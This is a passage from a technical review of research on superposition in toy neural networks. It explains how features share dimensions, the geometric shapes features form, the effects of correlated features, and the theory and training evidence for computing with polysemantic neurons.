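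Storing the sum of two equally important features and outputting half of it for each gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Dropping one feature and outputting its average gives the same loss, but a network without a bias can't output the average. Its loss from dropping a feature is p/3, so storing the sum is better. McGrath's "confused feature" arrangement may therefore be less important in the full network, which has a bias.

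Training doesn't always find the best arrangement. McGrath showed that the loss can have two separate minima, and that the better one can be harder to reach from random starting weights. Shi and colleagues point out that the trained diagram shows the arrangement training reaches, which may not be the best one.

A replication in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) ran into a related problem in networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature could have its own dimension. At a sparsity of 0.99, about 82% of the features still appeared to be in superposition. The cause was insufficient training, a particular risk with sparse data because each feature is rarely active. A phase diagram made from trained networks can therefore exaggerate superposition at high sparsity, where the theory predicts it.

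With three features in two dimensions, the extra feature can share a dimension with one of the others, or the other two can share one and leave it a dimension of its own. In the simple calculation, with the other two features at importance 1 and p below 4/7, the extra feature gets its own dimension as soon as its importance exceeds 1. With two features in one dimension, it needed an importance of 17.5 at p = 0.1, because the network could only make room by dropping the other feature entirely. How a network treats a feature depends on what else it has to store. Elhage and colleagues did not include the arrangement in which all three features share the two dimensions, and larger networks turned out to have many more possible shapes.

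### Capacity as a budget

The phase diagram shows that features are ignored, shared or given a whole dimension, and a more general account of why came a month later. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated dimensions as a budget that training divides among the features. They defined the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

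where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself, and it is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality. It is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all the others and ½ for each member of an opposite pair. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities can't add up to more than m.

Moving a little capacity from one feature to another lowers the total loss if the second feature's loss falls by more than the first's rises. At the best allocation no such move remains, so a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature with a fractional capacity. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than this common value, and a whole dimension if even the last small amount reduces it by more.

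Features share dimensions when capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each addition to a feature's capacity helps the network less than the last. The network then does better to spread capacity over many features. If returns increase instead, it does better to give some features a whole dimension and the rest nothing. At least in the networks that Scherlis and colleagues studied, returns diminish for sparse features and increase for dense ones.

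They worked this out exactly for a different toy network, whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with too few squaring neurons. Here vᵢ plays the role of importance. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

(k − 1) Σ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The two parts again correspond to benefit and interference. The number k is the kurtosis, which is high when a variable is usually near zero but occasionally large, and is 3 for a bell curve. As k rises, interference matters less in comparison with representing the features well.

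Sharing is worthwhile only when k is above 3. For features spread evenly around zero when active, k = 1.8/p, so the density p must be below 0.6. This is close to the 4/7 from the two-feature calculation, but the networks and data differ enough that the agreement may be partly coincidence.

At a density of 0.1, k is 18. If only one dimension is available for two features and the second is half as important as the first, the formula gives them capacities of 0.71 and 0.29. The second gets no capacity once its importance falls below about 0.12 times that of the first.

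These smoothly varying fractions are the main difference from the network of Elhage and colleagues. When Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network, Elhage's had a large region where a feature's capacity stayed close to ½, presumably because the feature was paired with another pointing in the opposite direction. In their own network, capacity changed abruptly from 0 to 1 when features were dense but rose gradually when they were sparse. Features in Elhage's network also shared dimensions over a wider range of importance. With six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the rest could be in superposition.

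Both networks ignore some features, give others their own dimensions and make the rest share, so this pattern seems fairly robust. The abrupt switch into and out of sharing is less robust, since a network with the same kind of budget can change gradually. A large model could therefore use superposition without showing an abrupt switch.

### Thousands of features

Most of these results come from networks with at most a few dozen features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the original network with 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average. When h had few dimensions, the features split into a group with directions of substantial length and a group with directions of almost zero length, even though all the features had identical statistics. As the number of dimensions in h grew, more features joined the first group, until the network represented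 all of them at a critical width.

The fraction of features represented rose continuously to 1, so an individual feature can be clearly represented or clearly not while the network as a whole changes gradually. The network always represented more features than it had dimensions, so it used superposition on both sides of the transition. When some features were active more often than others, it tended to represent the more frequent ones first.

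The critical width also helps to answer how many features can fit. Exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space, but in the toy network, adding features at a fixed density also increases the number active at once. Using a result from compressed sensing, Elhage and colleagues derived a lower bound on the dimensions needed to recover all n features accurately, proportional to

n × p × log(1/p).

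At a given density, the number of features that fit is therefore at most proportional to the number of dimensions. The limit is much higher for sparser features. Leaving aside an unknown constant factor, it is about 22 features per dimension at a density of 0.01 and 145 at 0.001. Guo and colleagues found that the critical width follows the same formula in trained networks.

### What the authors expected to generalize

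Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear what would generalize, but they ranked their findings by how likely they were to hold in real networks. They expected superposition to appear there, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons seen in the versions of the toy network with neurons. They were much less certain about the geometry and the sudden jumps they had seen during training. They also asked how superposition would change if features were not independent, which they had only begun to explore.

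The best validation offered in "Toy Models of Superposition" is that its results agree with what researchers had already observed about polysemantic neurons. In InceptionV1, for example, such neurons are more common in later layers. Later layers detect more specific features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. These features are presumably sparser, so the toy results predict more superposition there. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if the layer distinguishes many rare meanings of the same word, such as "die" in English and German.

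This is a limited test because Elhage and colleagues already knew of these observations when they made the comparison, and nobody had measured how sparse the features were. More specific features could also produce more polysemantic neurons for other reasons, for instance because people find those features harder to recognize.

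## The shapes that features form in the toy network

Features can share dimensions in many arrangements, which the phase diagram groups into a single outcome. The easiest example is five features in two dimensions, because one can draw each feature's direction as an arrow on paper. When Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on features that were always active, it stored the two most important features as perpendicular arrows and did not store the rest. At a sparsity of 80%, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

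The main experiment used 400 features and 30 dimensions, with features that were independent, equally important and equally sparse. Because each represented feature has a direction of length close to 1, the sum of all the squared lengths is roughly the number of features represented. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

This average fell unevenly as the features became sparser. It stayed close to 1 at first, and then close to ½ over a wide range of sparsity, where the features had formed opposite pairs. As long as features far outnumbered dimensions, the size of the network had little effect on the average, because doubling the dimensions also doubled the number of features represented.

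### How much of a dimension each feature gets

An average can hide differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues also calculated the dimensionality of each one (the capacity of Scherlis and colleagues, written slightly differently):

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how crowded its direction is.

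For directions of length 1, the simplest shapes give:

- **Opposite pair.** Each feature overlaps with itself by 1 and with its partner by −1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- **Triangle.** The directions are 120 degrees apart and overlap by −½, so D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3.
- **Pentagon.** Each feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbors and by −0.81 with the other two. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, so D = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5.

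The features in each shape divide the available dimensions equally. Two features in one dimension get 1/2 of a dimension each, three in two dimensions get 2/3, and five in two dimensions get 2/5. Four features at the corners of a tetrahedron get 3/4 each, and eight at the corners of a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees, get 3/8.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of each feature and found clusters at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. They expected another cluster at 1 but did not see it. When features are dense, representing individual features gives the network no advantage over representing mixtures of them, so few features have a dimension exactly to themselves.

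### Points on a sphere

Most of these shapes also solve a problem from physics. The Thomson problem asks how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on the surface of a sphere. Suppose the toy network represents a fixed number of features at length 1, with equal importance and no bias, and that only one feature is active at a time. The only part of the loss that depends on the arrangement is then

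Σ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

summed over pairs of different features. Minimizing it means spreading points over a sphere, as in the Thomson problem, but with an unusual kind of repulsion. Two points push each other apart only while the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, because the ReLU removes negative interference.

The antiprism is good evidence for the analogy, since eight electrons also form an antiprism rather than a cube. Features at the corners of a cube would also have a dimensionality of 3/8, so dimensionality alone can't explain why the antiprism forms. The difference is in the positive overlaps. Each corner of a cube overlaps by 1/3 with its three nearest neighbors, so the squares of its positive overlaps add up to 0.33, compared with only 0.26 in an antiprism of suitable height.

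The analogy is less exact for the pentagon because the calculation above assumes no bias. Neighboring features in the pentagon overlap positively, so the network needs a negative bias to remove the interference.

Even a shape with no positive overlaps works only for some inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that with the triangle, the network recovers any single active feature exactly, whatever its strength. But if all three are active with equal strength, the activations cancel to zero, the same as for an empty input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this with colors. If red, green and blue form a triangle in two dimensions, a dark red and a light salmon have the same activations.

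When only two of the three features are active, the activations determine both strengths, but the toy network's simple readout still gets them wrong. If both features have strength 1, each reads back as 1 − ½ = ½.

### Why large arrangements split into small pieces

The network mostly built small shapes in mutually orthogonal groups of dimensions, though it could have spread its features over a single shape using all 30 dimensions. Mathematicians call a combination of shapes in orthogonal dimensions a tegum product.

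The simplest mixed example is a triangular bipyramid, which has five corners in three dimensions. It consists of a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it. The dimensionalities of the network's features clustered at 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair, rather than the 3/5 each would have if all five shared the space equally. The total is still 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. Elhage and colleagues suggest that many higher-dimensional solutions may be combinations of shapes with one, two or three dimensions, which would explain why three-dimensional shapes appeared in a 30-dimensional network.

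Geometry explains part of this. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 directions can all have negative overlaps with one another, which allows two directions in one dimension (an opposite pair), three in two (a triangle) and four in three (a tetrahedron). A network can fit more features without positive overlaps only by dividing them into orthogonal groups. Even then, the limit is two features per dimension, and only an arrangement made entirely of opposite pairs reaches it. Any arrangement with more features per dimension, such as a pentagon or an antiprism, must have some positive overlaps, which probably explains why the average stayed at ½ for so long.

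Small groups also limit how many features can interfere with one another. Suppose 50 features share 25 dimensions. The network could store them as 25 opposite pairs, or spread them as evenly as possible, so that any two features overlap by 1/7 or −1/7. In both cases, the squares of a feature's overlaps with the others add up to 1. With pairs, all the interference comes from one partner and is harmless unless both features are active. In the even arrangement, it comes from all 49 other features. If the 50 directions add up to zero, 21 of each feature's overlaps are positive, so even a single active feature causes false signals unless the network has a negative bias.

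The even arrangement is better if the network only has to identify which features are active. "Towards a mathematical theory of superposition" studies this task with features that are either 0 or 1. Its results imply that the even arrangement succeeds for every combination of up to three active features, while opposite pairs can fail with only two, if both belong to the same pair. But training minimizes the average error, and when features are sparse, two features in the same pair are rarely active together. The toy network's features also vary in strength, so a bias large enough to remove the interference would also remove weak signals.

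### The theory of tight frames

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains the fixed fractions in terms of how crowded each direction is. With F = WWᵀ, the crowding along a unit vector u is uᵀFu, the sum of the squared dot products between u and every feature vector. A feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by the crowding along its own direction.

In one example, five features, "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails", are represented in three dimensions. The first three form a triangle in a plane, and the other two form an opposite pair perpendicular to it. The crowding is 3/2 in every direction within the plane and 2 along the perpendicular axis, so each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has a dimensionality of 1/2.

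Ivanov and colleagues then trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 identical features, between 16 and 512 dimensions (m), and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In all of them, the dimensionalities added up to approximately m, the maximum possible. They proved that if the total is exactly m, the features must form orthogonal groups. Within each group, the crowding must be the same in every direction, which makes the group a tight frame.

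The proof uses the fact that each feature's dimensionality can't exceed WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ, and that these limits add up to m. If the dimensionalities also add up to m, every feature must be at its limit. That happens only when each Wᵢ is an eigenvector of F, meaning that F stretches it without turning it. Features that F stretches by different amounts are orthogonal, and those that it stretches by the same amount form a tight frame.

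Scherlis and colleagues had proved an equivalent result in 2022, so the main new evidence is that so many trained networks come close to the maximum. The networks fall furthest short of it at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several groups. This matters because superposition is also strongest at high sparsity.

Ivanov and colleagues describe their result as a complete account of the toy network's geometry. It identifies which arrangements use all the available space, but not which of these training will produce. A cube and a suitable antiprism are both tight frames, as are 25 opposite pairs and the even arrangement of 50 features. F is the same for the last two, although the overlaps between individual features differ.

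Scherlis and colleagues partly explain why features form small groups. Within a single large tight frame, a feature's squared length must be proportional to its dimensionality. With separate small frames, the network can scale each group independently, although the dimensionalities in each group must add up to a whole number. Their own network, which computes a sum of squares, performs best with that proportionality anyway, and it puts all its partly represented features into one large group. For the ReLU network with identical features, avoiding positive overlaps seems a more direct reason for small groups, since there is little reason for identical features to differ in length.

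The difference matters for interpretability. If features form many small groups, a researcher can rotate the axes so that each axis responds to only a few features, which is impossible if the features form one large group.

Exact shapes also seem to matter less in larger networks. According to "Towards a mathematical theory of superposition", typical combinations of active features can be recovered whenever the directions are close to a tight frame and all the overlaps are small. Even on the hardest combinations, randomly chosen directions do nearly as well as perfectly regular ones, handling fewer active features by a factor of only about √(log n). Guo and colleagues therefore associate pairs and polytopes (polygons, polyhedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents) with networks that have few dimensions and few active features. Their approximation for large networks treats overlaps as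 random noise and predicts the loss of trained networks well, without assuming any particular shape.

### Making one feature rarer

Identical features are unrealistic, so Elhage and colleagues tested what happens when one feature differs from the rest. They started with a pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, and varied how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from it when it became more common and closer to it when it became rarer.

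The pentagon stretched gradually until one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the other four. It then collapsed into two pairs of features, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Leaving out a feature adds less to the loss the rarer that feature is, whereas keeping the pentagon causes positive interference among the four more common features. The collapse happens where the losses of the two arrangements cross, which makes it a first-order phase change.

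Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so a single run could show the collapse in the wrong place. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Still, they took the result as a hopeful sign that unequal features distort the regular shapes rather than produce entirely different ones.

### Features that occur together or never do

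Correlations between features change the arrangement more fundamentally. Elhage and colleagues tested two extremes. In a correlated set, the features are always active together, though their strengths vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

When two features must share one dimension, the network can store them in opposite directions or merge them into their sum, as in McGrath's "confused feature" arrangement. The table gives the loss without a bias when each feature is active with probability p, with values for p = 0.1.

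| How the features occur | Opposite directions | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | p/3 = 0.033 |
| Independently | p²/3 = 0.003 | p/3 − p²/4 = 0.031 |
| Always together | p/3 = 0.033 | p/12 = 0.008 |

Opposite directions work perfectly for two features that never occur together, but badly for two that always do, because those cancel every time. Merging features that always occur together works fairly well, since each can be estimated reasonably well from their sum.

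Accordingly, when trained on two anticorrelated pairs in two dimensions, the network placed the members of each pair opposite each other. With two correlated pairs, it placed the members of each pair at right angles, so that every feature was opposite one from the other pair. Three correlated pairs did not fit this way in two dimensions, so the network put the members of each pair side by side in a hexagon, a shape that six independent features do not form.

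When space was even tighter, the network merged correlated features into their principal component, which for two features is their sum divided by √2. In the experiment with three correlated pairs, this depended on density:

| Density | Merged pairs |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.05 | none |
| about 0.05 to 0.15 | one |
| about 0.15 to 0.2 | two |
| above about 0.25 | all three |

At densities above about 0.5, the network's solution was equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Superposition is therefore suited to sparse features and PCA to correlated ones, and the toy network can mix the two.

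In a larger network with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were also nearly orthogonal to one another, although the 20 features were in superposition overall. If large models do the same, the features active on a particular kind of text might hardly interfere with each other, and researchers could study them on that text with simple methods such as PCA.

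Correlations in the data influence which features share dimensions, so different models may well group the same features. A researcher therefore might not find polysemantic neurons by checking which groupings differ from one model to the next, though this could work if networks grouped features at random.

### Correlations in real text

Features that are always or never active together are extreme cases. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same toy network on the correlations between real words. Each feature represented one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. It was 1 if the word appeared in a passage and 0 otherwise.

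With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. Their overlaps were positive, which would have counted as interference to avoid in the original experiments but was often useful here. For example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, so part of the signal for "Christmas" can come from "December". The months formed a circle, reflecting which months appear together. Researchers have also found such circles and clusters in language models, and polytopes don't explain them.

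The clusters weakened as the number of dimensions rose to 800, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights. They explain that weight decay favors relying on correlations between features because this requires smaller weights. If the network relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each feature needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If it relies on correlations, as PCA does, the squared lengths only need to add up to the number of dimensions.

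In a smaller test, the same network represented 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

These results fit the earlier finding that correlated features sit side by side when space is short. But in the original experiments, giving correlated pairs even less space made the two features in each pair indistinguishable. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the simple pairwise correlations in those experiments. With the richer correlations of real text, features can overlap heavily and remain distinct.

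### What to look for in a large model

The toy network's geometry suggests several tests:

- If features form regular polytopes, they should fall into small groups that are orthogonal to each other, and their dimensionalities should cluster at fractions such as 1/2 and 2/3.
- Features that often occur together should be nearly orthogonal, even if the model as a whole uses superposition.
- Features that never occur together should point in opposite directions, or at least have negative overlaps.

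Polytopes are the least likely of these to carry over to large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true", but studied it because any part that did generalize would be very useful. Dimensionality is also difficult to measure in a large model, because the formula needs the directions of all the features. If researchers miss some features, the denominator is too small and the dimensionalities of the others look too high.

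The prediction about correlated features is more plausible but harder to disprove, because the toy network places them at right angles, side by side or in the same direction, depending on how much space it has. Unless a researcher has an independent estimate of how crowded the model is, only correlated features pointing in opposite directions would clearly contradict the prediction.

The prediction for anticorrelated features is more definite, but it is hard to test because sparse features rarely occur together even when they are independent. If two independent features are each active on one input in a thousand, both are active on only one in a million. A researcher would need many millions of inputs to show that features this sparse are anticorrelated, and representing them differently from independent features would do little to improve the toy network's performance.

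## From storing features to computing with them, 2022 to 2026

Polysemantic neurons are in layers that compute new features from old ones, but the main toy network only copies its input and has no neurons in its compressed layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained two kinds of network with hidden neurons, one that still copies its input and another that has to compute something from it.

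### A hidden layer with nothing to compute

The copying network adds a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of W now connects one feature to one neuron, so the weights show directly which features a neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues used 10 features and 5 neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. These small networks were hard to train, so the team trained 1,000 versions of each and kept the one with the lowest loss.

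As the features became sparser, the neurons changed from monosemantic to polysemantic, first representing a few features each and then more. At some levels of sparsity, both kinds of neuron appeared in the same network, as they do in real models.

But copying an input doesn't require a hidden ReLU, which only restricts how the network can store features. Suppose two features form an opposite pair, so that one neuron receives x₁ − x₂. When only the second feature is active, this value is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the feature is lost. With a bias of 1, the neuron receives x₁ − x₂ + 1, which is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the output layer can subtract the 1. Training produced this solution. When the neurons had biases, they all became positive, and when they didn't, a network with enough features approximated a bias by averaging over many of them. Elhage and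 colleagues considered this a significant argument against studying the model.

The number of polysemantic neurons depends on where training starts as well as on how scarce neurons are. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks with hidden neurons were trained to recover features from a mixed input. When training started from negative biases, a large fraction of the neurons became monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when there were fewer neurons than features.

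### Computing absolute values

To give the hidden ReLU a purpose, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature, with active features now ranging from −1 to 1. Two neurons can compute this exactly, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution. The main experiment had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When the features were dense, the network used each neuron for a single feature. When they were sparse, it shared its neurons among more than 40 features and still approximated the absolute values usefully.

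At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many neurons had one large weight for a primary feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations came almost entirely from its primary feature, and its weaker ones came from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in language models, one of the more suggestive similarities between the toy networks and real ones.

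Elhage and colleagues also worked out how some of the shared neurons function. One neuron receives 2a − ½b from features a and b, and its activity is multiplied by ½ for a's output and by 2 for b's. When only b is active, with value −1, the neuron's activity is ½, which correctly adds 1 to b's output and only ¼ to a's. When only a is active, with value 1, the neuron's activity is 2, which adds a false signal of 4 to b's output. A second neuron then subtracts more than 4 from b's output, and the ReLU on that output turns the negative result into zero. They call this asymmetric superposition with inhibition.

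The network also has a ReLU on each of its 100 outputs, one per feature, which brings the total to 140. This is still fewer than the 200 that the exact solution would need, but the output ReLUs remove much of the interference. In a transformer, an MLP layer adds its results to the residual stream through a linear map, without a separate ReLU to clean up each feature. The inputs are also unrealistic, because each feature has its own coordinate. The experiment therefore shows that neurons can share nonlinear work, but not that a network can compute when its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition.

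### Many logical ANDs on few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a network for a harder task, computing the AND of every pair of n features. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and only a few are on at a time. The AND of "French" and "dogs", for instance, is 1 only for a French text about dogs. One neuron can compute a single AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but with a separate neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

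Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron is active only if at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of two features, one averages the activity of all the neurons connected to both.

Take 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are then connected to both "French" and "dogs", and about 10 of those are also connected to "mentions a number". The average reading depends on which features are on:

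| Features that are on | Reading for "French AND dogs" |
|---|---|
| French, dogs | 1 |
| French | 0 |
| French, mentions a number | about 0.1 |
| French, dogs, mentions a number | about 1.1 |

Every neuron here is polysemantic, but together they give a fairly accurate answer. Making the connections sparser as the number of neurons grows reduces the error, which is roughly proportional to 1/√m for m neurons. If each input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed for a fixed error grows only as a power of log n. If the inputs are also in superposition, a single layer needs about √n neurons according to the detailed theorem, or n^(2/3) according to the more cautious abstract, ignoring logarithmic factors.

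Hänni and colleagues also proved that one can read all these ANDs off a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. This suggests training could easily arrive at something similar. The result also means a researcher may be able to read a property from a network's activations even if the network never uses it.

### How noise accumulates over layers

A small error in reading a feature at one layer can become a large one several layers later. Suppose each layer has 10,000 neurons and represents 20,000 features, each written to 100 random neurons with random signs, and one feature is on.

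1. The active feature shares an occasional neuron with each of the others, so the reading of a typical inactive feature is wrong by about 0.01.
2. The next layer reads all the features and writes them to new sets of neurons. Each neuron receives about 200 features, and their errors, which have random signs, add up to about √200 × 0.01 = 0.14.
3. Reading a feature again averages over its 100 neurons, which reduces the error to about 0.014. The new sets of neurons also overlap, which brings the total to about 0.017.
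4. The same thing happens in every later layer. After nine more layers, the error is about 0.45, nearly half the size of a true signal.

The error grows because each time the network reads more features than it has neurons, it multiplies the existing error by roughly √(n/m). The error does not compound in a network that only stores features and reads them once.

Hänni and colleagues solve it by inserting an error-correction layer after each layer of computation. Because the features are on or off, each neuron in the second step should receive a whole number. A pair of ReLUs can round values between 0 and 1:

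3 × (ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔))

This gives 0 for anything below ⅓ and 1 for anything above ⅔. Adding more ReLUs of the same kind extends the rounding to other whole numbers. In the example, an error of 0.14 usually disappears, so only the new overlap of about 0.01 remains after each layer.

Correction works only if the combined error on a neuron stays well below ⅓. That error is roughly √(n/√m) × 1/√m, so n can be at most about m^1.5. Within this limit, alternating layers of computation and correction can carry out very long calculations, with errors on only a negligible fraction of inputs.

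Rounding would destroy features whose exact strength matters, such as the graded ones in the toy networks. There is weak evidence of error correction in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Hänni and colleagues cite the finding that its outputs barely change when researchers alter its activations slightly, but a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons.

### Storage and computation have different limits

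Exponentially many features can fit in a layer if only a few are active at a time. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network can't compute nearly as many. They proved this by counting the different tasks a network might have to perform.

Suppose a network's task is to rearrange 1,000 features into a particular order. If the network's design is fixed, it needs different weights for each of the 1,000! possible orders. Specifying an order takes log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,530. Specifying how to compute K features takes on the order of K log K bits, both for this task and for computing a chosen list of pairwise ANDs. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least on the order of √(K log K). A layer with m neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/log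 m features.

The limit does not depend on the activation function, and it holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is less than one half. It does not apply to computing the ANDs of every possible pair, because a network that computes all of them doesn't need to encode which pairs to compute.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit, using about √K log K neurons, while Hänni and colleagues need about K^(2/3) for a comparable task. The main difference is that Adler and Shavit give each output its own random set of neurons and send both inputs of an AND to that set. This works best for inputs that contribute to few outputs, and the design handles the others separately. Thresholds remove the noise, as in the correction layers, so one can chain many layers.

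These designs assume that very few features are active at once. The number of neurons in Adler and Shavit's design grows by a factor of roughly v × 2^v × log n for v active features. For 20 active features, v × 2^v alone is over 20 million. This isn't a proven minimum, but it shows how far the theory still is from language models, in which many features may be active at once.

### Whether training finds such solutions

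Designing a network by hand shows that a computation is possible, but not that training will produce it. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the ANDs of all pairs of inputs and obtained dense circuits, unlike the sparse connections in the theoretical designs.

Another apparent success turned out to have a different explanation. Braun and co-authors trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 features. A network of this size can always compute 50 of them exactly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution and treated all the features alike, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions on 50 neurons.

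Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an unintended effect of the network's residual connection, which carried the input past the neurons through random, slightly overlapping directions. The overlap mixed small amounts of other features into each target, and the neurons could lower the loss by helping to reproduce the mixture. The improvement grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing. A good loss and evenly shared neurons were therefore not reliable evidence that the network was computing in superposition.

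Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and confirmed that a network trained in the ordinary way then computes half the features and ignores the rest. They got a different result by changing the loss from the square of each error to its fourth power. Two errors of 0.7 add up to 0.98 when squared but only 0.48 when raised to the fourth power, while a single error of 1 gives 1 in both cases. The new loss is therefore lower for small errors on every feature than for large errors on a few.

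With two features active on average, the network learned all 100 about equally well. Its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best alternative without superposition. Each feature activated a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 sets. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activity onto the neurons of a second feature whose set was the same size, the network's largest output always switched to the second feature. They also built networks by hand from similar sets, and the loss was only about 12% higher than the trained network's, so the two researchers seem to have understood most of the mechanism.

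This is the best evidence here that training can produce computation in superposition, and the sets of neurons resemble those that Hänni and colleagues proposed. But training had to use a different loss from the usual squared error, which did not work. All five exponents above 2 that were tested did. The absolute-value network shared its neurons under a squared error, probably because it had a ReLU on every output to remove interference. Language models train on another loss, based on the probability they give to the next word, and nobody has shown which toy network, if either, is the better guide to their neurons.

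### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) trained a network much like the original toy network, but with at least as many hidden dimensions as features, no biases and only one feature active at a time. They also penalized the total size of the activations.

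The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same amount, while the rest of the loss strengthens them in proportion to their size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature is connected to only one neuron, usually the one it was most strongly connected to by the random starting weights.

Two features start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its place on that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU separates the features perfectly, and nothing in training pushes them apart. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the shared neurons involve opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

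n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/4m.

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons, and about 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed well with the formula. In a network with superposition, sharing becomes unnecessary once there are as many neurons as features, but accidental sharing becomes rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

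The features that share a neuron also have overlapping directions, even though the layer has enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal. So even a measured overlap between two features doesn't prove that the layer has too few dimensions.

No one knows how often this happens in large models. A commenter on the post predicted that the effect would shrink, perhaps to nothing, if features were sometimes active together, because opposite pairs would then cause errors. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the result depended on features not being active together, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The penalty is also rarely used to train large models, though Shi and colleagues report that noise can have a similar effect.

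### What storage can tell us about neurons

The original toy network is a reasonable model of the residual stream, which also stores features without having neurons of its own. Applying its results to an MLP layer requires the further assumption that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. This doesn't follow from the residual stream storing many features, because each MLP layer could compute only a modest number of new features and leave the others unchanged. The number of features in the stream is also a poor guide to how many a layer computes, since the limits on storage and computation are so different.

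Polysemantic neurons can't fill this gap, because they can also arise by chance. This matters for Linsefors's November 2026 argument about the first such neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't give the number of features or the angles between their directions. Recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons would be stronger evidence, but given what random layers can do, it wouldn't show that the model uses those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could test this by moving activity between neurons because they had chosen the features themselves, whereas researchers studying a language model first have to find the features.

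## Sparse autoencoders return to language models, 2022 to 2024

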